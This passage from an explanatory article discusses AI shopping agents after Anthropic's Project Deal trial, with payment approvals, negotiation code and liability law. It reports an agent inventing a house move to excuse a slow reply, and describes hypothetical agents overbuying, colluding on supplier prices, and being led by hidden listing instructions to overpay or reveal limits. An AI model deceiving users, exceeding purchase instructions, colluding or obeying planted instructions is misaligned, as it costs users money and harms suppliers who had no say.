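The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models, and they were trading with colleagues. One told the interviewer he wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic also designed the experiment and analysed the results. According to dgallitelli, it didn't register its analysis plan in advance and hasn't released the data.

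Nobody in the market was trying to exploit anyone else's agent. A hostile seller might hide instructions in a listing to make a buyer's agent overpay, or trick the agent into revealing its price limit. Anthropic lists both risks, but Project Deal didn't test them.

Some agents made things up even when they had no reason to deceive. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. That did no harm, but a similar invention about a bike's condition could lead a buyer to pay too much for it.

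### Agents that spend money in real shops

By late 2026, AI agents were buying things outside experiments, but mostly without bargaining. Most online shopping has fixed prices, as Practical Ecommerce points out, so Project Deal is more relevant to places where people haggle, such as Craigslist, wholesale sourcing and freight. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026.

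These services also give users more control than Anthropic's participants had. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers. According to a Polish news report, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), users check the products and the total before confirming each purchase. Walmart planned to require approval by default but let users allow an agent to spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. In a survey reported by Digiday, only 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

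Requiring approval restores the user's right to refuse a deal, and would probably have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But the bike's owner still wouldn't have known that another agent could get $65 for it. A spending limit protects users less, since it caps the total loss but allows any number of bad purchases below the cap.

Business agents have more room to negotiate. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents are already negotiating supplier contracts, but a supplier may not have an agent of its own. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a Singapore pilot in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. The pilot was meant to test authorisation and payment, and the article mentions no bargaining.

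The shared technical standards have a similar gap. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that let an agent reach a service, pay for it and prove its identity, but none of them determines who gets something when several agents want it.

A developer at the technology company Cognizant writes in *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) that systems in which agents negotiate and complete purchases "are not practical yet", partly because people don't trust them with money. In his demonstration, ordinary code sets the price using the Nash solution. If a traveller will pay at most $1,000 and the seller will accept at least $910, the code sets a price of $955. If the seller's minimum is above the traveller's maximum, there is no deal. The traveller must approve any offer before paying.

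This prevents a sale outside either side's stated limit. But a traveller who enters $950 instead of $1,000 would pay only $930, so both sides still have a reason to misstate their limits, as in the earlier split-the-difference game. In a later version, described in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a personal agent bargains with a hotel's agent through the same kind of code, but this is also a demonstration.

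### Who pays for a bad deal

Documented losses from bargaining between two deployed agents are hard to find. Lawyers expect disputes, but their examples are mostly hypothetical. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000.

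PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes another hypothetical case, in which several buyers' agents agree never to pay suppliers above a certain price. The agents get lower prices at the expense of the suppliers, who had no say in the deal. The buyers could then face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with their AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

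An agent can't be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so a person or company has to bear any loss it causes. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says the rules between a user and her bank are fairly clear. If she gives an agent her bank credentials, the law presumes she authorised its transfers, even if it exceeded her instructions. Credit cards give her more protection because she can dispute a purchase she hasn't accepted or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

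The law is much less clear about disputes between a user and the company that provides her agent. Greenwood says in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that there is no definitive ruling on who is responsible when an agent buys something its user doesn't want. Providers can try to settle this by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would make companies liable when their agents hack something, but it isn't aimed at bad bargains.

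If the participant with two snowboards had bought the second from a shop by bank transfer, he would probably have had no claim against his bank. The shop would have delivered exactly what his agent ordered. His remaining claim would be against the agent's provider, and he would have to show that buying a snowboard he liked was outside the agent's instructions.
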